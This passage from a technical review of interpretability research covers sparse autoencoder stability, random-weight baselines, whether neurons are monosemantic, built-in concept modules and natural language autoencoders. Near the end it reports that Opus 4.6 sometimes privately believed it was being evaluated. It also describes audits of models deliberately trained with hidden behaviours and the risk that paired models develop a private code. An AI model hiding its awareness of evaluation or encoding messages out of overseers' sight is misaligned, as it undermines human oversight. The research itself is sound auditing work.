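If $d_i=(1,0)$ and $a_i=(0.4,0.5)$, the formula gives $w_i=(1,0.5)$, which has the required dot product of 1 with $d_i$. The encoder can still differ from the decoder in every perpendicular direction. SAEs with this constraint had almost no dead latents on both models tested, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, their decoder directions were also more similar across seeds. It is unknown whether these benefits persist in much larger models.

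Brzozowski and Chung also dispute the stability reported for Archetypal SAEs, an earlier design that ties latents to typical examples in the data. They attribute it to a shared starting point rather than the design. Even genuine stability does not prove that a decomposition is correct. A method that returned the model's own neurons would give identical results every time, but those neurons would be as polysemantic as before.

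### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs for transformers with random weights often do not score much lower on interpretability than SAEs for trained transformers. A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so a high score does not show that an SAE has recovered learned features.

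They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each.

| Version of the model | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Trained | everything |
| Fully randomised | only the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Randomised except embeddings | the trained vectors for input and output tokens, plus the mean and variance of the other matrices |
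| Initial state | the random weights that Pythia had before training |
| Noise control | the trained weights, but every occurrence of a token enters as new random noise |

The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents per SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores from the random versions overlapped with those from the trained model, while the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction showed a similar pattern. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the subject model grew. The score therefore became less informative at larger sizes, where researchers depend on it most.

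The noise control helps explain the result because, in the other versions, the same token always enters as the same vector, and even a random network passes on much of that information. Text is already sparse, since any particular word is absent from most positions. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the token "file" in a network that does not represent the concept of a file. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may add sparse structure.

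Some interpretability researchers replied that the scoring method was to blame. A latent that fires on one token is the easiest to describe and judge, so a dictionary full of them gets a high average score. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had examined a one-layer transformer with random weights and found many single-token latents, along with others that fired on text such as code or LaTeX without any pattern they could explain.

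Heap's team found the same difference with a measure called token entropy. If a latent's activation is spread over tokens in proportions $p_v$, its entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

The entropy of a latent's token distribution is 0 if the latent fires on a single token and 2.08 if it fires equally on eight. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it stayed lower and did not rise in the same way. Because the noise control had high entropy throughout, high entropy is evidence that a latent is more than a token detector only when the latent also has a good description.

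The reply is therefore right about the cause, but it doesn't solve the problem with the score. Heap and colleagues claim that average interpretability scores cannot establish that a dictionary has found meaningful latents, though they do not claim that trained models lack such latents. They also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

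Reproducibility distinguishes features of the model from products of the method better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov's team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still had high interpretability scores. The size of the dictionary could explain part of the collapse. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents can't give each token its own latent, and the tokens that get one may differ between runs.

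### Random directions inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the SAE instead of the subject model. They made three restricted versions of an SAE, each with about 74,000 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One has a frozen decoder, so every latent must add a fixed random direction. Another has a frozen encoder, so each latent responds to a fixed direction and training can change only its threshold and decoder direction. In the third, soft-frozen version, decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. If the usual scores depend on learned directions, ordinary SAEs should do far better than all three.

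| Measure and SAE design | Ordinary | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, JumpReLU | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions, BatchTopK | 0.90 | 0.88 | — | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Identifying a concept with one latent, BatchTopK | 0.70 | — | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact but not others (RAVEL), BatchTopK | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

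The soft-frozen SAE comes closest overall, but it is also the least random. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Among 74,000 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.1. Turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises the similarity to about 0.68, just below the threshold for a match in the seed studies. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal. Its success suggests that an SAE can do well even if its latents stay fairly near their random starting points, which would also help explain why the latents depend on the seed.

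The strictly frozen versions are a better test of the claim that random directions are good enough. They are much worse at reconstruction and worse at changing facts, so learned directions contribute to both. They do as well, or nearly as well, at identifying a concept with one latent. Korznikov's team attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since almost any concept will match some of its tens of thousands of latents by chance. Learning may also contribute, because the frozen-decoder version still has a trained encoder, which can learn when each latent should fire.

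The RAVEL scores need similar caution. The test trains a mask to choose which latents to change, so some of the ability to edit a fact comes from the mask. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a case against SAEs. They propose that a new SAE design should beat the frozen versions by a wide margin before anyone takes its scores as evidence of real features.

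### When the true features are known

On artificial data, researchers can check an SAE's latents against the features they planted. In Korznikov's synthetic experiment, three of the four SAE designs often learned the wrong directions while scoring well, so good scores on a real model do not establish that the SAE's latents are right.

Those SAEs at least had the correct L0, which nobody knows for a real model. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that choosing the wrong L0 leads to wrong latents. A small example shows how this can happen when features are correlated.

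Take two perpendicular features that always have strength 1. Each occurs alone in 10% of activations, both occur together in 70%, and neither occurs in the remaining 10%. An SAE has two latents, but only one may fire at a time. If the latents match the features exactly, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.70. It does better by leaving the first latent alone and turning the second towards the first feature by an angle $\varphi$, where

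$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2q}{p}$$

Here $q$ is the share of activations with both features and $p$ is the share with only the second. The best angle is 43 degrees, and the error falls to 0.048. The second latent now fires exactly when the second feature is present, so its examples would look perfect. But its direction has a similarity of 0.73 with the second feature and 0.68 with the first, so steering with it would add almost as much of the first feature as of the second.

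Allowing too many active latents causes a different problem. If both latents may fire, the correct pair reconstructs everything exactly, but so do other pairs. For example, the first latent could point along (0.8, −0.6) while the second keeps its correct direction. To represent the first feature alone, the SAE fires them at 1.25 and 0.75:

$$1.25\,(0.8,-0.6)+0.75\,(0,1)=(1,0)$$

Reconstruction error does not favor the correct pair. An L1 penalty would, because the strengths add up to 2 with the wrong pair and 1 with the correct one, but TopK has no such penalty. This may partly explain why TopK SAEs for GPT-2 became less stable as $k$ rose, while those with an L1 penalty stayed much more reproducible.

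Even with the right L0, a sparse autoencoder can't separate features that always occur together. In the example, as $p$ shrinks towards zero, the second latent becomes an equal mixture of the two features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

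Synthetic data may misrepresent real activations. Korznikov's synthetic features occur independently and all lie along straight directions. Comparisons between SAE designs also differ between synthetic data and real models. On the synthetic data, TopK recovered many more features than BatchTopK, which the researchers attribute to TopK's strict limit on every activation. On GPT-2, the two had almost identical reproducibility and reconstruction. The synthetic tests show that an SAE can score well with the wrong latents, but we can't use them to calculate an error rate for a dictionary trained on a real model.

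### Evidence that some latents are more than artifacts

The three arguments are less convincing for latents that respond to the same concept in very different forms. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on sentences in several languages and on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. The tokens in those sentences have little in common, and a photograph has no words. There is no reason to expect a random network to give all of them a shared direction, so the model must have learned the connection.

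Similarities between different language models are also evidence of learned structure. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, which found that SAE latents from different models span similar spaces. This fits the results across seeds, where spaces were also more reproducible than single latents. The finding is weaker evidence that individual latents are real units, because models trained on similar text will share many of its statistical patterns, and the same SAE method may divide those patterns in the same way for both models.

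Latents with specific causal effects are harder to dismiss as products of the method. Swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the capital that researchers had predicted, which a random direction would be very unlikely to do. But a causal effect does not rule out other ways of dividing the same space into latents. In the example with the wrong L0, the mixed latent would affect anything that depends on either feature, and a researcher who tested only the expected effect would miss the other one.

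### What would count as a model's own concept

A combination of tests could make a strong case that a latent is one of the model's own concepts, though no single result can show it. The latent should reappear in SAEs trained from independent starting weights, and preferably in SAEs with other widths and sparsity rules. It should respond to the concept across different wordings, and SAEs trained on a randomised copy of the model should have no equivalent latent. Changing the latent's activation within its normal range should have the effects its description predicts and few others.

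Researchers would need to compare the latent with other directions in the same space to rule out other ways of dividing that space into features. Suppose later layers use three perpendicular features separately. Moving the activation one unit along (1, 1, 1) changes each feature by 0.58, whereas moving it one unit along one feature's axis changes that feature by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. If a latent has a larger and more specific effect than nearby directions, the model probably uses that direction as a unit. If many directions have similar effects, the whole space is a better candidate for the model's concept.

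The Texas latents would meet part of this standard. Their effect was specific and predicted in advance, and a similar circuit exists in Llama 3.1 8B. But the researchers changed a hand-assembled group of latents. The result is good evidence that the model represents Texas somewhere in the space those latents span, but it does not establish that any one of them is the right unit.

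## Neurons, trained-in concepts and text as alternatives to learned dictionaries

Unlike an SAE latent, a neuron is certainly part of the model's computation and does not depend on a researcher's choice of width, sparsity rule or starting weights. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be interpretable. In 2026 several groups retested this with better tools and larger models, and some concluded that the apparent mixing was mostly an error of observation. Others tried approaches that need neither interpretable neurons nor a dictionary, such as building named concepts into a model during training or having a second model describe activations in ordinary sentences.

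### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

The 2026 debate is about the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. In many recent language models, each of these neurons multiplies two numbers that it computes from the incoming activation $x$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. SiLU works as a gate because $\mathrm{SiLU}(t)$ is close to $t$ when $t$ is large and close to zero when $t$ is very negative. If $g\cdot x=2$ and $u\cdot x=-3$, the neuron's activation is about −5.3, so it adds a large multiple of $-w$. If $g\cdot x=-3$ instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.4.

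A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may therefore still have a single effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example from Llama 3.1 8B in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron adds the token "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns John the Evangelist. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds $-w$.

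Because $w$ is fixed, a neuron whose $w$ mixed two unrelated concepts would tend to add both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts added at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A researcher looking for one neuron per fact would often fail, much as someone looking for a New York City latent might find only its parts.

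These results are about what neurons output. Monitoring a model through its activations also requires knowing when a neuron fires, and the John neuron's activation alone doesn't show whether the text is about hacking or scripture.

### Apparent mixtures as generalisation

Nick Cammarata makes the strongest claim about neurons. He started OpenAI's 2023 project to describe neurons automatically and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the original evidence for superposition.

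His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as proof that networks pack unrelated things together, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Those extra cases matter because people can nearly always find a common theme in examples they have already seen, so a theme is more credible when it also predicts new ones.

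Cammarata calls the general process recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that responds to one pattern starts responding to related ones, and then to patterns related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would instead group unrelated things because they rarely occur together. If a neuron's meanings are related, researchers can use the ones they know to find the others, which they could not do if the mixture were arbitrary.

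Some neurons look as if they fire on unrelated inputs until someone does a lot of work to find the connection. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier language model that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and so did the translated Bengali.

Cammarata also retrained versions of InceptionV1 on the same training data with later architectural improvements. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. With the improvements and no change in size, he judged that 99% to 100% were. He then varied the size over a 300-fold range and found the models broadly interpretable at every size. Small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and large versions had neurons for specific cars.

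This resembles feature splitting as a dictionary gets wider, except that the divisions come from the model's own training. A researcher could still have no single unit for the general concept. Cammarata expects behaviour such as deception to consist of many smaller building blocks, so he recommends mapping the whole network before trying to measure any one fuzzy concept.

In earlier work, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, another old image model, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Cammarata could explain this result, since he blames old architectures for messy neurons. But it does mean that only some models have readable neurons, so researchers have to check each model.

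### What 90% of poles means

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is evidently one end of a neuron's range, since a neuron can fire strongly in either the positive or the negative direction. If a neuron responds to Colorado at its positive end and to legal contracts at its negative end, it counts as two poles that each respond to one concept, even though the neuron responds to two unrelated concepts. The pole is still the fairer unit for comparison with SAEs, because an SAE also needs two latents for a signal with two directions.

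The choice of threshold affects the result even more. Suppose a neuron activates 1,000 times in a sample of text. The 60 strongest activations are on the Titanic, the next 200 are on other voyages and steam engines, and the remaining 740 have no common theme. The neuron looks specific to the Titanic if we count only the top 60, looks like it also covers related topics if we count the top 260, and looks like a mixture if we count all 1,000. Cammarata describes a real Titanic neuron with weak activations on voyages and old technology, and says that including more weak activations mostly adds related meanings. In the sets of neurons he examined more closely, about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures when he counts only strong activations, but those samples are small.

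Researchers can also set the cutoff in different ways. If a neuron's strongest activation is 20, a cutoff at half the maximum keeps everything above 10, while a cutoff at the top 3% might keep everything above 4. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron by its own natural range and is somewhat against standardising. That may suit the study of individual neurons, but it makes audits of two models difficult to compare. Results also depend on the tool. The Titanic neuron often detects that "boat" comes next, but Cammarata's tool at first classified those cases as unrelated functions because it used only earlier text.

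IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. This is hard to settle by argument, because some readers would accept "V-shapes" as a single concept, while others would see "cats, cars and pool tables" as three. Cammarata says that little in interpretability depends on exactly what counts as one thing, but the percentage of neurons counted as single-meaning depends heavily on it.

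As thezvi points out, the 90% does not measure the same thing as the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project found interpretable in GPT-2 XL, though many readers compared the two. Cammarata's new audit of GPT-2 XL provides a closer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons to have one main meaning. Sampling error on that figure is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools and different criteria.

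The rise from 70% in GPT-2 XL to 90% in Qwen3-32B is the closest thing to a scaling result for language-model neurons, and it fits Cammarata's claim that bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. But one figure counts neurons and the other counts poles, and the models differ in architecture and training data as well as size. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If the share is about 90% at both 32 billion and a trillion parameters, neurons would at least not be getting harder to read over that range, which no one has shown for SAE latents.

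### Testing the descriptions

Nanda also worries that a partial understanding of each neuron will not add up to a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. This is hard to rule out because there are so many possible combinations. If 300 neurons are strongly active at one layer, they form about 45,000 pairs, not counting larger groups or other layers.

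Goodfire followed the essay in November with a more quantitative study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The table shows the main results alongside the closest tests for SAEs.

| Test on neurons | Result | Closest SAE test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero | loss rises by 2.9% | spliced loss | the remaining activations keep their exact values, and attention still runs normally |
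| Predict from a description whether a neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | detection | very similar |
| Simulate a neuron's strong activity token by token from its description | restores 73% of the damage that could be restored after ablation | replacing latents' strengths with predicted ones | one neuron at a time |

The ablation result shows that the model depends mostly on strong activations. If 4,000 expert neurons run on a token at some layer, the ablation leaves about 310, still several times the 50 or 100 active latents in *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries. The 2.9% rise in loss may also be larger than it sounds. Under the exponent assumed earlier to illustrate compute-equivalent scores, an ordinary model would reach the same loss with about 56% of the compute. Comparing this with the 10% for GPT-4's SAE favors the neurons, however, because that SAE had to reconstruct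 everything in the residual stream, including the outputs of attention and earlier layers.

The 95% score has the same weakness as detection scores for latents, because random text is easy to reject. Simulation is the most informative of the three tests, because it measures whether a description is accurate enough for the model to use. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best simulation within the test's limits would undo 0.008 of that increase. A score of 73% means that activations guessed from the description undo about 0.006. The test resembles the one that Bricken and colleagues found too expensive in 2023, except that it replaces a single neuron. If researchers replaced every neuron with its description at once, errors could accumulate, as happens when SAEs replace the activations at many layers.

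Tigges and colleagues also studied what each neuron does in the computation by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the cases where it fires into modes with similar connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Such a mode has little effect on an average, but it could be what an auditor needs to find.

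They include random-direction baselines in this analysis, but not in the three headline scores. Sparsity is the clearest example of why the baselines matter. If activity along some set of directions followed a bell curve, the strongest 7.8% of values would hold about 38% of the total squared activity, so setting the rest to zero would discard most of the signal. High scores for neurons are evidence that neurons are the model's natural units only to the extent that they exceed the scores for arbitrary directions on the same test, as the experiments with frozen SAEs showed for latents.

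Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAEs directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, several months before the essay appeared. They found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and traced circuits through the neurons instead. This removes the main reason to use a dictionary for circuit tracing, because the neurons are exact and produce no error nodes. It doesn't show that neurons are as readable as SAE latents, however, and when Templeton and colleagues gave random latents and random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet the same interpretability tests, the latents did better. Goodfire's scores would be easier to interpret alongside those of a matched SAE for the same model, judged by the same language model on the same text.

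Goodfire, which IBTimes UK reports was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, has a commercial interest in how scale affects the concepts inside models. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes a Goodfire training technique that depends on reading those concepts, and reports that the company is betting that larger models represent them more cleanly. So far Goodfire has tried the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Some of the warmest praise for the essay came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability. An observer quoted by thezvi found interpretability researchers more reserved, including Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE study.

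### Neurons as detectors

If neurons have clear meanings, they should be useful without further training. Their practical results so far look rather like those of SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

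SAE latents also did worse than trained classifiers in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. Neurons have the advantage of taking less compute, since they don't require training a dictionary for each layer. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, which is better than SAEs did in *AxBench*, though the two studies used different tasks.

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original versions. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. Neurons keep their positions through fine-tuning, so a researcher can compare them one by one. An SAE is less convenient for this, because a dictionary trained on the original model may have no latent for what fine-tuning added.

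### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Most SAEs work on the residual stream, and readable feed-forward neurons would not show that features in the residual stream have separate directions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a note on the Alignment Forum, explains why these are separate claims and describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For instance, a model could store its features along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons.

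The reverse is also possible. Three neurons could each respond to a single concept and write to a two-dimensional residual stream along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.6,-0.8)$, the directions of the toy dictionary in the first section. The three concepts would then overlap in the residual stream, even though each has its own neuron.

Real models have far more neurons than residual dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. If 70% of those neurons each wrote a distinct concept to the residual stream, well over 200,000 concepts would have to share 1,600 dimensions. Neurons with clear individual meanings would then be evidence for superposition in the residual stream. This evidence is weaker if many neurons write variations on the same few concepts, which is possible under Cammarata's picture of branching, related meanings.

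Neurons might be expected to be more readable than individual numbers in the residual stream, because the gate acts on each neuron separately, making it a natural unit of computation. Nothing in the basic design of a transformer treats the residual coordinates that way, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the computation essentially unchanged. In practice, some coordinates are unusual, though that doesn't make them interpretable. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm for these models, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

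Neurons are therefore a more direct alternative to transcoders, which also describe feed-forward blocks, than to residual-stream SAEs. Neither neurons nor transcoders describe how attention moves information. But a researcher who can interpret the neurons has less need to untangle the residual stream, because much of its content came from neurons whose activity is already recorded. The rest came from the token embeddings and the attention layers, and the neuron studies provide little evidence about how much of the model's knowledge comes from those sources.

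### Concepts built in during training

A developer can also avoid the problem of finding a model's concepts by choosing them in advance. The model then contains a concept module, which expresses the activation in terms of listed concepts before the computation continues. In simplified form, it passes on

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(x)\,v_i + r(x)$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, and $r$ carries whatever the list leaves out. The equation looks like an SAE's reconstruction plus its error. The difference is that the later layers learned to work with these concepts, so the module is part of the model and not an approximation made afterwards. Guide Labs, a company that builds models designed to be interpretable, published scaling laws for models with a concept module in August 2026.

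A scaling law for the loss of such models can measure how much extra compute the module requires. If a model with the module needs 1.2 times the compute of an ordinary model at every size, the overhead stays proportionate as models grow, but if the multiplier rises with size, the approach becomes less attractive for the largest models. The closest SAE measure is Gao and colleagues' compute-equivalent score.

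A module can reach low loss even if its concepts don't match their labels. The channel $r$ could carry most of the information, as the dense channel of Deng and colleagues did for some of the model's most important directions. The exact values of the concept strengths could also encode information that the labels don't describe. For example, a module might set "French" to 0.80 when the user is a chef and 0.81 when the user is a lawyer. A person reading the list would see the same concept in both cases, but later layers could process the two values differently. A developer could test for both problems by removing $r$, rounding the strengths and measuring the loss again at each model size.

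Coverage is easier to count for trained-in concepts than for an SAE because the developer writes the list. But the developer also chooses how long the list is, whereas Templeton and colleagues' boroughs test measured whether a dictionary had found concepts the model had already learned. A comparable test would prompt the model about concepts outside the list and check which parts of the model carry information about them. A company that sells interpretable models also has an incentive to prefer measures on which built-in concepts do well.

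### Descriptions in ordinary language

A dictionary restricts descriptions to a fixed set of latents, each of which still needs a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) replaces the dictionary with text. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the subject model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a written explanation, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original.

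The text explanation replaces the sparse code and can hold a similar amount of information. English carries very roughly one bit per character, so a 100-word explanation holds about 600 bits, while the choice of 32 latents from a dictionary of 16.8 million holds about 650. Text also has the advantage that it can express how concepts relate. "The user is a lawyer asking about a chef" differs from "the user is a chef asking about a lawyer", though both could activate much the same latents.

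Nothing in the training explicitly rewards explanations for being true or readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which an odd choice of words gives the reconstructor information that no human reader would guess. The verbaliser can also invent details. For example, if an activation represents French cooking, it might write that the user is a chef in Lyon. If the reconstructor produces almost the same activation with or without the chef and the city, these false details hardly affect the reward. A person reading the explanation cannot distinguish them from the part that mattered. An SAE label can also be misleading, but researchers can test it many times because it stays the same whenever the latent fires, whereas each NLA explanation is new.

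Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that explanations became more informative during training in all three models they tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For example, the explanations revealed a user's gender or occupation when the text implied it. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, NLAs indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt, which is appropriate because the explanations may contain made-up details.

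On an automated benchmark, agents with NLAs also did better than baseline agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is a better test than judging whether explanations are plausible, since the benchmark's designers know what is wrong with the model. Anthropic evaluated its own method on its own models, but it released the code, along with trained NLAs for popular open models, so outsiders can repeat parts of the work.

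Opus 4.6 is far more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, so NLAs have been applied to larger and more recent models than SAEs have in published scaling studies. NLA explanations become more informative with more NLA training, but this does not establish that they improve as subject models grow. Reconstruction error can be used to compare the two methods, since both turn an activation into something readable and back again. A fair comparison would fix the subject model and layer, match the information in the text to that in the active latents, and then measure the spliced loss. It would also require removing sentences from the explanations one at a time to see which ones the reconstructor used.
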